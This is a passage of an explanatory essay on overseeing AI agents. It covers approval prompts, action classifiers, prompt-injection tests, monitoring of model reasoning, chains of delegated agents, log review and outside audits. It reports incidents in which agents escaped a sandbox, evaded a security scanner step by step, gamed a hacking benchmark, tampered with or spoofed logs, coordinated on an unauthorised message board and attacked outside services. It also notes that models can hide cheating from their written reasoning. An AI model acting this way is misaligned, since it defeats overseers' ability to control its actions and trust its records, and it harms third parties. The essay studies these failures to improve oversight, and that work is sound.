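Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex ones, where approving each step is less practical. An AI model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether a person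 reviewed the work later. Given how often the testers approved a dangerous command, a person's involvement is also weak evidence of careful checking.

Agents can reduce the burden of monitoring by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions show the user where the agent is unsure, but they don't help the user catch mistakes the agent makes confidently.

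The amount of work to supervise has kept growing. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At 120 actions an hour, the average user would have 2,400 actions a week to check.

### Watching an agent while it works

A person who watches an agent live can stop it before a small mistake grows. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that this works only if the person understands what the agent can do, sees enough of its work and has real control over it. Someone with a pause button still needs to be able to tell when to press it. They add that reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because people stop expecting mistakes.

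Some of the evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. A fly's left and right legs alternate as it walks, so the lead researcher could check the work quickly by plotting the positions of both. If the two lines did not rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong before the labelling began.

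A check like this takes seconds, whereas the researcher might learn nothing from a scrolling list of the agent's commands. But it misses some errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs, and the plot looks right.

The researcher could warn the agent about such errors in advance, but his team argued over how much to put in the instructions. An agent given few details had to choose its own method and might choose badly, but if the scientists gave many details, they would have done much of the thinking themselves and the test would no longer show whether the agent could do it. Ordinary users face the same choice, since the more carefully they specify a task, the less work they save by delegating it.

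### Review by another AI system

An AI reviewer can keep up with an AI agent, and it does not tire. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, examines each action before it happens and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions herself.

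Anthropic ran the classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown the testers, and the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943, which is very little added protection for the extra interruptions.

In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. Evidence from ordinary use is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the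 groups may have differed in other ways, and the harm ratings came from an AI model.

In harder tests, Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's classifier initially missed 12 per cent of them, and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic notes that these attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so the miss rate in ordinary work should be different.

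A second test measured protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent that reads it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with the automated check. However, only 0.09 per cent succeeded without it, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the check's effectiveness.

Anthropic carried out or paid for these tests of its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents work longer. Independent researchers would need to repeat the comparison with developers working on their own projects. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

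### From single actions to sequences

An agent can cause harm through a series of individually acceptable steps. If a payment system refuses any purchase above $500, an agent can still spend $18,000 in 40 purchases of $450. A reviewer would notice this only by looking at the purchases together.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which the company let some employees use under monitoring. In one test the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions told it to post the results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the public benchmark it was working on told participants to submit results to GitHub, a public site for sharing programs. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. A sandbox, software that restricts what a program can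 reach, should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one found a weakness in it after an hour.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but this did not keep the results private because other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

In another task, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked it, the model got past the scanner in several steps, each of which might have looked acceptable on its own.

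OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to keep following its instructions through long tasks, because it had found that models' recall of instructions declined as the work went on. Finally, it built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews the record and decides whether the agent may continue.

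OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage only because it timed out before running, so the low rating depended partly on luck.

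The company then restored limited access. In July 2026 it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, but that is a short period, and the monitor may have missed some incidents. The first version of the safeguards also interrupted people more than necessary, and OpenAI has been adjusting them. Safeguards that are too lenient will miss more incidents, but if they stay too strict, people may learn to dismiss the alerts, as Claude Code's users did with requests for approval.

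### Reading the model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work. A principal who reads this reasoning may learn what the agent is trying to do before it succeeds, which can't be reliably inferred from a list of its actions. In OpenAI's case, the model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the scanner.

A model's written reasoning is stronger evidence when it reveals misconduct than when it looks innocent, just as a merchant would learn a great deal from a confession in his representative's diary but little from the lack of one. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), points out that the reasoning a model writes does not always match the process that produced its answer. Passi and Singh have a similar objection to asking an agent to explain itself afterwards. The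 explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and the principal is still relying on the agent's own report.

OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began to release in September 2026, is harder to monitor. Developers who penalise a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating may also teach it to keep cheating without mentioning it.

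### When agents delegate to other agents

An agent supervised by a principal can hand parts of its task to other agents. Suppose a user asks agent A to organise a conference. A gives the travel arrangements to agent B, which gives the hotel bookings to agent C. A may have no agreement with C, and B may not want to reveal who its supplier is.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that B should monitor C and send A a signed report of what it found. A then checks how well B monitors C, perhaps by requiring an independent body to certify B's methods. Each agent is also responsible to the one that delegated to it, so if C books the wrong hotel, A holds B liable, and B can seek compensation from C. Each agent passes on only the permissions needed for the part of the task it delegates, so C might be able to book rooms but not read the user's email.

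A digital signature proves that the report came from B and that nobody has altered it since, but not that B did the checks. Suppose C completes 1,000 bookings, of which 50 are wrong. A diligent B finds 40 of the errors and approves the other 960 bookings, including ten bad ones. A careless B approves all 1,000. Both can send A the same confident report. If A itself checks a random sample of 100 approved bookings, it should find about one error with the diligent B and five with the careless one.

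A could learn the same thing by inserting known errors into C's work and counting how many of them B reports, much as Anthropic inserted dangerous commands into its testers' sessions. Either method takes some work, but far less than repeating everything B does. The test is less reliable if A, B and C all run on the same model, because A may then overlook the errors that B overlooked. Tomašev and colleagues warn more generally that if many agents depend on a few underlying models, they could fail together.

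Instructions can also lose important details as agents pass them along. The user may have asked for a quiet hotel because one speaker is ill, but C might receive only a price limit and a date. Even if every agent follows its instructions correctly, the result may be one the user would have refused. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous.

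They cannot send every such question to the user, who would soon start approving them without reading. One proposed solution is a "liability firebreak", a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user to renew its authority. This gives the user fewer and more important decisions. But an agent's acceptance of responsibility is only useful if some company is liable for the agent and can pay.

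Stopping a chain of agents is also harder than stopping one agent. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes an agent's principal from its owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. If the user withdraws the first agent's authority, a later one may continue to make bookings on a computer that somebody else controls. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the system should cancel permissions along the whole chain as soon as it detects suspicious behaviour. They have not tested this or the rest of their framework.

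### Reading the log afterwards

When live supervision fails, the principal can read the log afterward. Passi and Singh describe how long this can take even for a trivial task. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them and might still not understand why the agents chose one source over another.

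Checking only the answer can miss serious errors. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly instead. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the result was close enough to pass the test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent got its answer. With different flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong result.

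A principal who sees only results may reward an agent that was lucky. Prat identified the opposite danger, in which a principal who sees only actions encourages agents to do what looks right. A principal who will delegate the same task many times may benefit more from reading a few logs closely than from glancing at every answer.

### The Hugging Face incident

A log is useful only if it is accurate, and agents in one incident tried to change theirs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined how they came to do it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices.

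The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, they had found a way to cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and some attempts involved tampering with logs. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

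noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives further figures from the report. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the main motive was to find out how the scoring program worked. Like the customs collector who undervalued cargoes, the agents were pursuing a measure of performance by means that its designers did not want.

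Most of the oversight methods rely on the assumption that the principal is watching separate agents, and the message board undermined it. The Royal African Company learned little from its senior man on the coast once he and his subordinate were trading together. Similarly, a monitor that examines one agent's actions may detect only that it read a message and ran a command. Somebody has to compare many agents' records to recognise a joint attack.

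There was also too much to read. At ten seconds a message, three people working eight hours a day would need about eight days to get through the board, and that excludes anything the agents did elsewhere. The record was unreliable in places, because 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A principal can reduce this risk by keeping the log on a system the agents cannot reach.

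### Misconduct that principals discover late

OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack for a week, according to unnamed sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. At 120 actions an hour, one agent would take about 20,000 actions in that time.

The first report of the incident was also incomplete. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported at the end of July that OpenAI had found further intrusions in the same incident, into four accounts on four other services. Anyone affected by such an incident therefore needs the investigation to continue after the attack stops.

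Another case took much longer to detect. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it in September. The detection lag of about two months was a third of the time a letter took to reach London from the merchant's port, although a record of the agent's actions could have reached OpenAI's computers in less than a second.

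A company may also know about misconduct and not tell outsiders who have reason to care. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI did not disclose the takeover and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the agents' activity for weeks. Better monitoring would not have helped the public here, because people at OpenAI already knew. For a customer or a regulator, the AI company is itself an agent that reports on its own conduct.

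### Outside investigators and auditors

An outsider can provide the independent report that a distant merchant lacked, if the company lets her see enough. The METR investigation had some features of a good audit. The investigators worked on site, and noze reports that they took no payment. They also stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted otherwise.

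But the investigators had only six days, and they needed OpenAI's permission to enter. A company that can refuse the next visit has some influence over investigators who hope to return, even if it never threatens them. An inspector who depended on the representative for lodging would have had a similar problem.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it wants investigators to find out which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. They would also assess whether the company's proposed fix addressed the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower account first.

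Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company all the time, would not have to start from nothing after each incident. They would know the company's systems and could notice problems it had not reported. They might also come to share the company's point of view. Olken suggested rotating the auditors of Indonesian roads for much the same reason.

A law could give auditors rights that do not depend on the company's goodwill. It could require a company to admit investigators after any incident above a certain severity, keep the relevant logs and report within a fixed time. The law would have to define that threshold carefully, because a company that decides what counts as serious could avoid many investigations. Legislators would also have to decide who chooses and pays the auditor, since an auditor who needs the company's business next year has a reason to be lenient.

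In the meantime, customers can obtain some of these rights by contract. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations refuse to adopt an agent unless the provider grants access to the logs of any incident and allows independent assessment. They also want each organisation to decide in advance who can stop an agent or withdraw its access, and to give that person the time and training to do so. Otherwise, they warn, the organisation may blame whichever employee was nearest when the agent failed. A large customer such as a bank or a hospital group may be able to insist on such contract terms, but an individual who clicks through a standard agreement cannot.
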